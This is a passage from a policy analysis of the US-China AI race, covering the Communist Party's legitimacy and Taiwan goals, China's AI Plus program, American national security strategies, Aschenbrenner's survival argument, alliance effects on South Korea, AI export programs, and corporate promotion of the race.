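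None of this has put the Party's hold on power in obvious danger. Asia Society's *China 2026* (2026) describes the system as more resilient than many people assume or want to believe, and Truex doesn't think it is close to collapse. On its strongest reading, Zhao's theory predicts that a broken promise brings an immediate crisis. That looks wrong for a slowdown of this size, though a much deeper or longer one could still prove him right.

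### The promises of national rejuvenation

Growth is also part of national rejuvenation, the Party's promise to restore China to wealth, strength and unity by 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic. At the 2017 Party congress, Xi said China would "basically" achieve socialist modernization by 2035 and become a great modern socialist country by mid-century. In his report to the 2022 congress, he specified that by 2035 China's output per person should match that of a mid-level developed country, and that China should be among the world's most innovative countries and largely self-reliant in science and technology.

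Some of these promises are easier to break than others. Anyone can check output per person in 2035, although the Party chooses the countries it compares China with. Xi said in 2020 that the economy could double by 2035, which requires average growth of about 4.7 percent a year. The goal of becoming a "great modern country" is vague enough that the Party could declare success under many conditions.

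The Party treats unification with Taiwan as part of rejuvenation because it regards the island's separation as a remnant of the period when China was weak. Japan took Taiwan in 1895, and the losing side in the civil war retreated there in 1949. In his 2022 report, Xi called unification a natural requirement of rejuvenation and refused to rule out force. He has said China can't keep passing the problem from one generation to the next, though he has set no public deadline.

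A lasting American lead in AI could make Taiwan easier to defend and so delay unification. The delay might do a Chinese leader less political damage at home than expected. Truex describes a survey by Liu and Li of more than 2,000 Chinese citizens. About 55 percent found armed unification acceptable, and about as many accepted the status quo, but only 22 percent accepted de facto separation. This was another online panel, and some respondents may have felt pressure to sound patriotic, but the results suggest that failing to take Taiwan would hurt a Chinese leader much less than visibly losing it. Truex sees nothing in public opinion that would force Xi to invade to survive politically, and thinks that if Xi did invade, it would mainly be out of his own ambition.

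Xi explicitly connects rejuvenation to technology. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that AI was a strategic lever for winning the global competition in science and technology and a resource for "leapfrog development." An American AGI would therefore undercut a promise Xi made personally, even if Chinese incomes kept rising.

### AI in China's economic plans

China's government wants AI to raise productivity as its workforce shrinks and older sources of growth, especially property, give out. Its main program is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The program aims to put AI to work in scientific research, industry, consumption, public services and government. Its targets are for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to adopt new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have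 an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. The Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, call for carrying out AI Plus in full.

Analysts disagree about whether Beijing also wants AGI or mainly wants AI used everywhere. Both camps rely on the same Politburo study session on AI, held in April 2025. In *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) emphasizes that state television's headline called for an "application-oriented" approach and that Xi talked about industry, data and training. Rinehart also cites an account of the 2024 session of China's legislature, according to which most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal with little connection to China's economic situation.

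Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* draws the opposite conclusion. At the same session, Xi called for advances in basic theory and told the Politburo to gain the upper hand in AI. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it adopted measures to explore new paths toward AGI. Shanghai started its own AGI program in April 2025. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, calls AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. On this view, adoption pays for research and maintains public support, while research gives China general AI that it controls.

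The evidence that China seeks AGI is strongest for cities and companies and weakest for Xi. Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi didn't use the term in his 2018 speech, and it reads his 2025 remarks as a tacit endorsement. The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous, because *tongyong* can mean "general-purpose." When more than 120 companies entered a "general AI" competition in Inner Mongolia, many may have been building applications on ordinary language models. But Rinehart's article predates AI Plus, and legislators' views in 2024 are a poor guide to leaders' views now. Beijing probably wants both AGI and AI adoption, with firmer targets for adoption.

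### Di Dongsheng's case for diffusion

In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng argues that China can win without reaching AGI first. Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often exchanges views with government officials. He says American AI developers expect a model to become godlike in a moment of enlightenment, and he compares them to Daoists seeking immortality. He sees Chinese companies as more like craftsmen, who improve particular tasks in mines, ports and hospitals and whose customers pay for the results.

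Di thinks AI may keep getting closer to superintelligence without ever reaching it. He expects the American AI boom to end in a crash during the 15th Five-Year Plan. In the meantime, he wants China to give its open models to the rest of the world and use subsidies, loans and diplomacy to get other countries to adopt them, at a loss if necessary. He likens this to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside," in which the Communists built up their strength in rural areas before taking the cities. He believes whoever can gather data from billions of people and attract the most talent will win.

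Part of his case is out of date. He reported that AI had made programming less efficient at some firms, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. His strategy depends instead on Chinese models being cheap and nearly as good as American ones, which is possible even if American models are several months ahead. The strategy would be at risk if American AGI could do valuable work that no Chinese model could do at any price.

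Di is more worried about what AI will do inside China. Earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others, but he expects AI to destroy jobs without replacing them, so that employment becomes a privilege. With youth unemployment already near 20 percent, this could seriously threaten public order. But most of the threat would come from China's own AI, which the government is trying to spread as fast as it can, so job losses add little to what Chinese leaders stand to lose from an American project.

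### From an American lead to a loss of legitimacy

For an American AGI to damage the Party through the economy, five things would have to happen:

1. The United States turns AGI into economic gains or pressure that China can't match.
2. Chinese growth or employment falls below what it would have been had the American project stopped.
3. Ordinary people feel the difference.
4. They blame the Party, and not Washington or their local officials.
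5. Their anger threatens the Party's rule in spite of censorship and the police.

In Case A, where China builds its own AGI some months later, the sequence probably stops at the second step. American companies might win some contracts and attract some researchers, but a few months is too short for most people's incomes to change. The Party has already lived through worse. Xi would be somewhat embarrassed, but China's own AGI would soon help him recover.

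Case B, a lasting American lead in the economy and technology, is more serious, but the second step is uncertain even here. Faster American growth doesn't automatically slow China's, and cheaper American goods and discoveries could even help it. China would have to be harmed in a more specific way, such as by losing export markets, being denied access to the best AI, or losing talent and investment. Di's strategy is vulnerable to losing export markets, because countries that might have adopted Chinese AI could choose something much better.

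Suppose these losses cut China's growth from 5 percent a year to 4 percent. After ten years, its economy would be about 9 percent smaller than it would have been, but still almost 50 percent larger than at the start. Most people can't observe the growth they missed, but they would notice lost jobs, cuts to health care or wages that stopped rising. The effect on legitimacy would therefore depend heavily on who lost and whether the government compensated them.

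The fourth step is the weakest when the United States is openly hostile. In the Carter Center survey, 62 percent of respondents wanted China to retaliate in a trade war even if this harmed China's own economy. Asked how China should respond to limits on chip exports, only 4 percent chose negotiating with Washington. Foreign pressure could therefore raise support for the Party even while making people poorer. But the survey asked about a hypothetical trade war, and people may be less willing to make sacrifices in a real and prolonged one.

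If the United States used its lead in AGI to become much richer without putting pressure on China, Chinese people would have no tariff or blockade to resent, and they might well ask why their own government had fallen behind. This would do more political damage to the Party than American threats would, unless the threats were too severe for China to resist.

On the fifth step, the list experiments suggest that many people already have doubts about the Party and that fear keeps many of them from protesting. AI surveillance could make that fear a stronger deterrent. But fear also leads people to hide their discontent, which makes it harder for the leadership to correct a policy before protests begin.

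A lasting American lead would threaten rejuvenation more directly, because it would contradict the Party's promises about technology whatever happened to incomes. The damage would depend partly on what the Party had taught people to expect. If it had promised the world's best AI, the failure would be obvious. Under AI Plus, the Party can use an easier standard, the share of Chinese factories and hospitals that use AI, even if the best models are American.

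## Assessing the danger to American primacy and security

American writing about Chinese AI often conflates the claim that a Chinese AGI would end American primacy with the claim that it would end American independence and self-government. Primacy here means being clearly stronger than every other country and shaping the international order. A country can lose primacy and still govern itself. Britain was the leading power for much of the 19th century and lost that position in the 20th, but it kept electing its own governments. However, the country that replaced Britain was the United States, a friendly democracy, and Americans who fear China don't expect it to be as benign.

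### Leadership and survival in official strategy

Most administrations set out their foreign policy goals in a National Security Strategy. These documents are partly meant to promote the administration, but they are the closest American equivalent to the Chinese texts that rank the Party's interests.

The Biden administration's main theme was leadership, and its fear about China was a fear about primacy. Its *National Security Strategy* (2022) called the United States the world's leading power and promised to keep the American military unmatched. It described China as the only rival that both wants to remake the international order and is gaining the power to do it. The administration called China "America's most consequential geopolitical challenge," but used stronger language for climate change, which it called "potentially existential for all nations."

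The Trump administration puts survival first. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) begins its list of aims with "the continued survival and safety of the United States" as a sovereign republic. It then names dangers including military attack, espionage, predatory trade, drug trafficking and propaganda. AI leadership is in a separate list of five core foreign policy interests, which calls for American technology and standards to "drive the world forward." The chapter on Asia discusses economic rivalry with China under the heading "Economics: The Ultimate Stakes."

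The 2025 strategy is less clear about dominance. The administration criticizes earlier leaders for wanting permanent American domination of the world and rejects global domination as a goal. It also wants the United States to remain the strongest, richest and most powerful country for decades, and to strengthen its "preeminence." These aims are compatible if domination means controlling other countries and preeminence means being ahead of them, but Beijing might reasonably see little difference. The administration also commits to preventing any other country from dominating the world and, in some cases, a region. A lasting Chinese lead in AI (Case B) might trigger that commitment, but a lead of a few months (Case A) probably would not.

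The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), released in January 2026, sets the goal of preventing anyone from being able to dominate the United States or its allies. The department writes that this doesn't require "regime change or some other existential struggle," and that a decent peace is possible on terms China could accept. It fears that China could effectively veto Americans' access to the center of the world economy if China dominated the Indo-Pacific. Americans would then suffer lasting economic harm but would still choose their own government.

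The department may have softened its language for Beijing's benefit. *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American officials had given China similar reassurances in private but had left them out of recent strategies. Fortune (2026) connects the friendlier tone to the administration's efforts to retreat from its trade war. Elsewhere in the strategy, the department calls China the most powerful state relative to the United States since the 19th century. Still, it would be odd for the government to volunteer that no existential struggle was necessary if it saw a Chinese lead as a threat to its existence.

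### What Americans gain from primacy

How much Americans would lose if the United States lost its primacy depends on what primacy does for them, which scholars have disputed since the end of the Cold War. In *Don't Come Home, America*, Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth defend a strategy they call deep engagement, in which the United States keeps its security commitments in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East and uses the resulting influence to protect its own security, prosperity and domestic liberty. They object to calling this strategy "primacy" because they think primacy is a fact about power, and that the United States would still have the greatest potential power in the world if it brought its troops home.

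The Belfer Center's *Why America Should Not Retrench*, a short version of the three scholars' 2013 article, lists the benefits of American security commitments. They calm rivalries in important regions and discourage countries such as Japan and Saudi Arabia from building nuclear weapons. They help keep sea lanes open, which makes shipping cheap. They also support the dollar's role as the main reserve currency and give Washington more say over international agreements. The scholars expected these commitments to cost about 3 percent of GDP a year in defense spending, less than half the Cold War average.

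Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks Americans could do without most of their country's primacy. In *A Grand Strategy of Restraint* (2008), Posen argues that the foreign policy elites of both parties support an activism that serves the country poorly, including the regular use of military power. Defense One's *The Moral Argument for American Restraint in Iraq -- and Beyond* (2014) summarizes one of his main reasons, which is that the United States is already extremely secure because its distance from other great powers makes it very hard to invade or even attack. Its nuclear weapons add to this protection. Posen also argues that American activism provokes rivals and lets rich allies avoid paying for their own defense.

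Although Posen favors restraint, he wants the United States to stop any single power from dominating Europe and Asia, since such a power could gather the resources to threaten America directly. He is also skeptical of preventive war, and considers attacking countries that are close to getting nuclear weapons an expensive and uncertain way to stop them. The same objection could apply to attacking an AGI project.

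In Case A, Americans would lose little on either view. The two views differ on Case B. If Brooks and colleagues are right, Americans could lose some of the dollar's advantages, favorable trade rules and the ability to set the terms of cooperation under a lasting Chinese lead. They would be poorer than they might have been, and probably less safe. In Posen's view, many of these losses would be tolerable, and some of the commitments at risk weren't worth keeping. He would worry much more if China used its lead to dominate Eurasia.

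Neither view is very reassuring in Case C, in which China has a decisive strategic advantage. Brooks and colleagues observe that the debate presumes American primacy, because American power and geography give Washington so many choices. Restraint is attractive partly because oceans and nuclear weapons make it safe. If Chinese AI could overcome both defenses, bringing troops home would not keep Americans safe.

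Politicians' beliefs matter more than which scholars are right when estimating a president's stake. Brooks and colleagues wrote in 2012 that American political leaders almost uniformly supported global leadership, while most scholars writing on the subject wanted the country to do less and public support for engagement was shrinking. The Trump administration has since adopted some of Posen's complaints, especially about allies who let Americans pay for their defense, but not his relaxed attitude toward American primacy.

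### The argument that survival is at stake

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued early and forcefully in his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. However, his argument is mainly about superintelligence, which he expects AGI to lead to quickly.

He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, working on military technology day and night. They might make a century of progress in less than a decade, so a country only a year or two ahead in AI could be decades ahead in weapons.

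Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what this would mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

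Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give an advantage large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence too. Besides the better sensors and missile defenses that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, he imagines swarms of mouse-sized drones sabotaging nuclear forces from inside the enemy's territory, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of months might be sufficient, in which case an apparent Case A would become Case C.

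Aschenbrenner also explains why defeat might be permanent. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. Robotic soldiers and police could be perfectly obedient, and AI could search the whole population for signs of dissent. He concedes that China's leaders might use such power responsibly, but he doesn't want American freedom to depend on that. He writes that "We owe our peace and freedom to American economic and military preeminence," so in his view losing that primacy would put both at risk.

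The argument is weakest on nuclear weapons. The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can win a conventional war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't show that better technology can disarm a nuclear power. China would have to find and disable almost every American nuclear weapon at about the same time, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many Chinese cities. China could never fully rehearse such an attack, and it would also have to build the drones and interceptors, probably in numbers that American intelligence would notice.

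These are good reasons to think that Case C would be hard to reach, but they don't make it less dangerous. If China did reach it, American self-government would last only as long as Beijing allowed, and no election or alliance could restore the country's ability to resist. The survival claim is therefore correct about Case C, and the disagreement is over whether a Chinese AGI would lead there.

Anthropic's *2028* is a more recent and milder warning. The company calls the prospect of the Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a good transition to powerful AI, and argues that such a lead would help China pull ahead in chips, biotechnology and materials. As an example of why being first matters, it says that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them together, the Party could have used it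 to get further into critical American infrastructure.

In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, but China shifts the balance of power by putting its AI to use faster. Its hackers gain more access to infrastructure around the world, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. Nobody conquers the United States, and the scenario falls short of Case A because China doesn't get the best AI first, although it could grow into Case B over time. Anthropic expects a continuing contest and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Aschenbrenner's argument, by contrast, depends on something close to a finish line, a point after which the loser can't recover.

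### Conquest, cold war defeat and a secure Chinese regime

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Arjun Panickssery argues that people who say America must win the AI race shift between three different fears. The table matches each fear with the mildest case in the report in which it could come true.

| Fear | What would happen | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | China overthrows the American government and controls the country | Case C |
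| Defeat in a cold war | China becomes richer and more admired, and much of the world adopts its system | Case B |
| A secure Chinese regime | AI protects the Party from any attempt to overthrow it | No lead at all, so Case A is enough |

Conquest requires Case C because in the other two cases the United States can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Political manipulation is the main complication because nuclear weapons don't deter it well. In Case B, Chinese AI might influence enough American voters to swing an election. That would damage self-government, but the losing side could still win the next election unless the manipulation continued indefinitely. The Communist Party would have no such second chance if it lost power, which is one reason a foreign information campaign frightens Chinese leaders more than American ones.

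Panickssery considers the fear of conquest unfounded because China has shown little interest in ruling distant countries. It has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defense treaty, with North Korea, while by his count the United States has more than 700 bases. China spends 1.7 percent of its GDP on its military, while the United States spends 3.4 percent, and it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It has also settled most of its land border disputes in Central and Southeast Asia peacefully, often taking the smaller share of the territory.

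He overstates the case when he writes that China has never covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. Under Mao, it supported communist insurgents in several Southeast Asian countries. But China's record since then suggests that its leaders care much more about their own region and their own rule than about governing Americans.

But this record comes from a period when China couldn't have conquered the United States even if it had wanted to. Panickssery raises this objection himself, noting that a European in 1895 might have dismissed American industrialization because the United States had almost no army and rarely acted outside its own continent, and would soon have regretted it. One of his readers goes further, arguing that China would obviously take over the world if a monopoly on superintelligence meant that doing so took little effort or sacrifice. "Obviously" is too strong,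 since leaders who could easily dominate the world might settle for making sure nobody could threaten them. But an American president could not safely rely on that, because in Case C there would be no way to correct the mistake.

The claim that the United States could lose a cold war with China is another version of the claim that it could lose its primacy. After such a defeat, Americans would live in a world with fewer democracies and more countries that looked to Beijing for technology and ideas. This could also weaken American democracy, but it would take years, and Americans could respond.

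Americans would lose the least from a secure Chinese regime. The Department of War has said that its aims don't require regime change in China, so a Party that nobody could overthrow would be compatible with the department's official aims. Most of the harm would fall on people in China, because the Party could use AI to watch and punish them on a scale that human police can't manage. Anthropic emphasizes this danger in its paper. It is a serious moral reason to care who builds AGI, but it isn't a threat to the United States. China could also use its own AGI this way even if an American company had built one first.

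### Dangers from Chinese AI that already exists

In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on what current Chinese models can do, Daniel Remler (2026) sorts the risks to American security into six categories. Three come from the Chinese state using AI directly: a stronger military, control of information and industrial dominance. The other three come from Chinese models spreading abroad, where they could help hostile groups, give Chinese intelligence access to foreign systems and make other economies dependent on China.

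The Chinese military has bought AI systems based on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and some units have begun to use them for intelligence work. Researchers at Beihang University, one of the military's partners, have filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions. Remler judges the models good enough for some analysis and planning but too immature for wider use. They need too much power to run on most weapons, respond too slowly, and perform badly when sensors fail or an enemy jams communications. He regards these as engineering and bureaucratic problems that China could solve.

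He expects cyberattacks to affect Americans soonest. The Chinese models he assessed could help with individual stages of an attack but needed human guidance for complicated ones, though newer models are probably better. Anyone can download many of these models and run them privately, so no American company can monitor the attackers or cut them off. DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as two American models, and users can remove even strong safeguards cheaply.

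Remler wants Washington to judge Chinese AI by what it can do, not by how far it trails American AI. A Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous even if an American one is better. Remler's advice is sensible for defending computer networks, but it also means much of the danger has little to do with who reaches AGI first. As with the deepfakes in Chen Yixin's warning, American leaders' stake includes only the extra danger that stopping a Chinese AGI project would prevent, such as more capable attacks later.

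None of Remler's six categories is the conquest of the United States. Industrial dominance and economic dependence threaten its primacy, while better weapons and cyberattacks could kill Americans without ending their government. Remler believes the Party's idea of its own security can't coexist with an American-led order, a much gloomier view than the Department of War's hope for a decent peace. Even so, the United States would survive the loss of that order.

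### What "we must win" leaves open

People who say "we must win" don't necessarily think the country's survival is at risk. The quotations that Panickssery collects express several different fears. The investor Marc Andreessen wants to win so that "our way of life is not displaced by the much darker Chinese vision," which sounds most like a fear of losing a cold war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about autocracies that nobody could reform or overthrow. Senator Ted Cruz warns that AI will reflect the winner's values and, if China wins, become a tool for global surveillance and control. That could mean anything from exported software to Chinese rule. Panickssery thinks people interpret most of these statements as warnings of conquest, but several of them don't go that far.

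Politicians also use this language about technologies that don't threaten the country's existence. In 2019, President Trump called 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks, a race that America must win. China went on to build far more 5G base stations than the United States, but this did not bring down the American government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan combines talk of a race with a program to export American AI, which makes more sense as a way to win markets than as a defense against conquest.

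An explanation of how Americans would lose control of their government, and why their nuclear weapons wouldn't prevent it, would be stronger evidence that someone fears for the country's survival. Aschenbrenner provides one, though it is speculative. A company executive who says only that America must win might believe him, or might want cheaper electricity and fewer regulations.

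## Assessing the danger to US alliances and technological lead

A Chinese AGI could damage American alliances long before it endangered the United States itself. To deter an attack on its own territory, the United States only has to convince other countries that it would fight back. Its allies depend on a promise that is harder to believe, that Americans would fight for them even if the enemy might then strike American cities. In 1961 France's president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John F. Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris. Denis Healey, who became Britain's defense secretary a few years later, thought that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but that it took a 95 percent chance to reassure the Europeans.

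### How South Korea might respond

South Korea is a useful example because it faces a nuclear-armed neighbor and trades heavily with China. The United States signed a defense treaty with it in 1953, keeps about 28,500 troops there, and has promised to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. North Korea's missiles can probably reach American cities, so de Gaulle's question of whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend an ally already applies to South Korea.

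In Case A, where China has AGI some months before the United States, South Korea would probably wait, because rearranging an alliance takes years and the gap would close sooner. In Case B, Chinese AI could make it much easier to find American ships, hack the bases that support them and build drones in huge numbers. Nuclear weapons would still protect the United States, but a war in Asia would cost more American lives and might end in defeat. South Koreans could reasonably doubt that a president would accept those risks to defend them.

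Seoul might then hedge by staying out of American disputes with China, because Beijing has retaliated against it economically before. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defense system, China stopped group tours to the country and closed most of the supermarkets that the Korean company Lotte ran in China.

South Korea might also buy Chinese AI, especially if no American product were as good. Its banks and hospitals would depend on a supplier that could cut them off, and the Pentagon would hesitate to share secrets with an army whose networks ran on Chinese software. Seoul would rather not depend on anyone. Segal includes South Korea and Japan among the "middle AI powers" that hope to rely less on both Washington and Beijing by becoming strong in some part of the technology. He doubts that this is realistic if AI starts to speed up its own development, because the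 middle powers would never catch up.

The most drastic response would be for South Korea to build its own nuclear weapons. It started a secret program in the 1970s and gave it up under American pressure. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, about 76 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have the bomb. President Lee Jae-myung has resisted this, saying in Washington in August 2025 that South Korea would keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Japan, an official in the prime minister's office told reporters in December 2025 that the country should have nuclear weapons, and the government quickly reaffirmed its policy against them.

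This debate is mainly about North Korea's missiles, China's military buildup and whether Americans are tired of defending other people. It would continue even if the United States stopped a Chinese AGI project, so an American president's stake includes only the extra doubt that the project would cause. The project might even push South Korea and Japan closer to Washington by making China more frightening, as long as they thought American help would still make a difference.

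If allies drifted away, the United States would also lose part of its technological lead. American companies design the leading AI chips, but allies and partners make much of what goes into them. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists South Korea as a leader in memory chips, Taiwan in advanced manufacturing, Japan in wafers and chemicals, and the Netherlands in the machines that print circuits. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have also joined the United States in restricting what China can buy, and an ally that wanted to please Beijing could lift its restrictions.

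### Dominance as a policy

The Trump administration has made technological preeminence an explicit goal. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. The administration expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also wants allies to build on American technology, and on its web page for the plan it proposes turning the current lead into "an enduring global alliance."

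According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got there first, so it concentrated on holding China back. Trump's officials disagree among themselves about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissing the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack," which makes dominance mostly about who uses whose products.

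A president who thinks this way would see a Chinese AGI as a commercial and diplomatic disaster, but could still hope to win customers back. He could also lose by his own measure without any Chinese AGI, if the world preferred cheaper Chinese models. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* observes that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

The main tool for spreading American AI is an export program that Trump created in July 2025. His order (Federal Register, 2025) links exports to stronger alliances and is meant to make other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI. Companies form groups that offer a complete package of hardware, data, models, security and applications. By July 2026 these groups had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).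 David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said this was three times what the government had expected and called the contest "a race America has to win" (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Officials also warned that they did not have enough staff to do the selling.

In November the department chose the first 33 groups (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments, and the chosen companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. The "SI" in the program's new name, American SI Exports, stands for "Super Intelligence," but the administration applies the label to AI products, including office software, that fall far short of superintelligence.

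Washington also uses AI exports to strengthen other relationships. In August the State Department started a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). In November the government agreed to let Qatar, which hosts a large American air base, import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). But the volume of sales may exaggerate what the government is achieving. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil warn against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

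### Cheaper Chinese models

China's open-weight models are the strongest competition for these exports. JPMorganChase cites estimates that worldwide downloads of Chinese and American models reached parity in 2025. It argues that a much cheaper model with 90 percent of the best model's capability will win in most real uses. Chinese companies have also spent years building telecommunications and cloud services in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which gives their models an established route into those markets. Vivek Chilukuri writes in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) that Chinese open-weight models are increasingly popular around the world because they are free and customizable.

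Download counts probably overstate China's position. The most capable American models are mostly closed, so people use them over the internet rather than downloading them. One download can also serve a million users or none. Still, the figures are a bad sign for a policy whose success is judged by adoption. The Action Plan acknowledges that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value."

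This advantage may not carry over to a Chinese AGI. Running a popular model can take more computing power than training it, so a Chinese company with the world's best AI might not have enough chips to serve users worldwide. It could release the model's weights and let foreign customers supply the chips, but then Americans could download the model too. If Beijing kept the AGI secret to protect its lead, it would give up the open releases that have spread Chinese models so widely.

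Stopping a Chinese AGI project also wouldn't remove the Chinese models that people already use. An American president would protect future customers and any current ones who would otherwise have switched to the AGI.

### What the American economy has at stake

American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, according to J.P. Morgan's analysts, who expected the figure to rise. That is about 1.6 percent of US GDP, although some of the money went abroad or paid for imported equipment. Almost all of it was private. Segal puts federal spending on nondefense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

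The stock market is more exposed than GDP. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. If a Chinese AGI halved their value and left every other company's unchanged, the index would fall by about 17 percent. That would hurt pension funds and people saving for retirement, but the index lost nearly half its value between 2000 and 2002 without threatening the American system of government.

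In January 2025, investors realized how good a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Its value recovered within months. A Chinese AGI would be a bigger shock and might do lasting damage to companies whose business depends on having the best model. Other businesses, such as hospitals and carmakers, could benefit from cheaper AI whoever made it, if Washington let them use it.

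Some of these losses might happen even without a Chinese AGI. JPMorganChase notes that the productivity gains needed to justify the spending haven't yet appeared in the wider economy, and that worries about a bubble persist. If American investors have overpaid, stopping a Chinese project would not prevent their losses.

A lasting Chinese lead (Case B) could therefore cost the United States export markets, a large part of its stock market wealth and much of its influence over technical standards. It would also weaken American export controls, since there is little point in denying China something it makes better itself. But the United States would still have its universities, factories, farmland and nuclear weapons. Its engineers could study the Chinese system. In his CNAS report, Stokes advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. If this worked,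 Case B would become a longer version of Case A.

### Who sets the rules for war, surveillance and genetics

Americans might want to lead in more than markets and weapons. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel argues that analysts neglect the moral questions that US-Chinese competition will help to settle. He points out that neither the Soviet Union's first satellite nor the American moon landing brought direct military or economic benefits, yet each became a powerful advertisement for its country's system. He expects AI to have a similar effect in four areas.

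| Area | Examples of what is undecided | Influence of the two superpowers | Chance that they cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms of conflict | How much human judgment weapons require | Medium | Low |
| State power | Surveillance, censorship, predictive policing | High | Negligible |
| Bioethics | Genetic engineering and embryo selection | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risks | AI in nuclear systems, loss of control | Medium | Medium-low |

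Drexel thinks China is ahead on state power. It has built a large domestic market for AI-enabled authoritarian tools and exports them, while democracies have been slow to work out a democratic version. On bioethics, he fears that China's record of reproductive control and disturbing genetic research shows how it would use AI that can design genomes. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* raises the related fear that Chinese systems would carry the norms of a government that surveils its own citizens.

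These are serious reasons to care who leads, but most of them concern other countries. If China led in AI, Congress could still ban the genetic engineering of babies in the United States and require a human to approve every military strike. But other governments might copy Beijing, and Americans might lower their own standards to compete. An American lead wouldn't settle these questions either. By Drexel's own account, American technology companies abroad often accommodate authoritarian governments, and less advanced countries can easily adapt AI for the battlefield whatever the superpowers prefer.

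Drexel concludes that even a near tie with China would be dangerous, because it would set off a race to the bottom, and that the United States should seek "decisive technical superiority." This is reasonable if cooperation is hopeless. But seeking superiority would also give Beijing more reason for alarm, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a bid to provoke sabotage.

### How companies promoted the race

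Companies with money at stake have encouraged Americans to see AI as a race their country must win. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Wang later wrote the MAIM proposal with two others, including Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a national commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

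Transformer traces this message to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American companies could leave them behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website claiming that a California bill on AI safety testing would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. A political group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies it thinks would help China win.

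Companies have used the AI race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's argument suits its business, although people at both may believe what they say.

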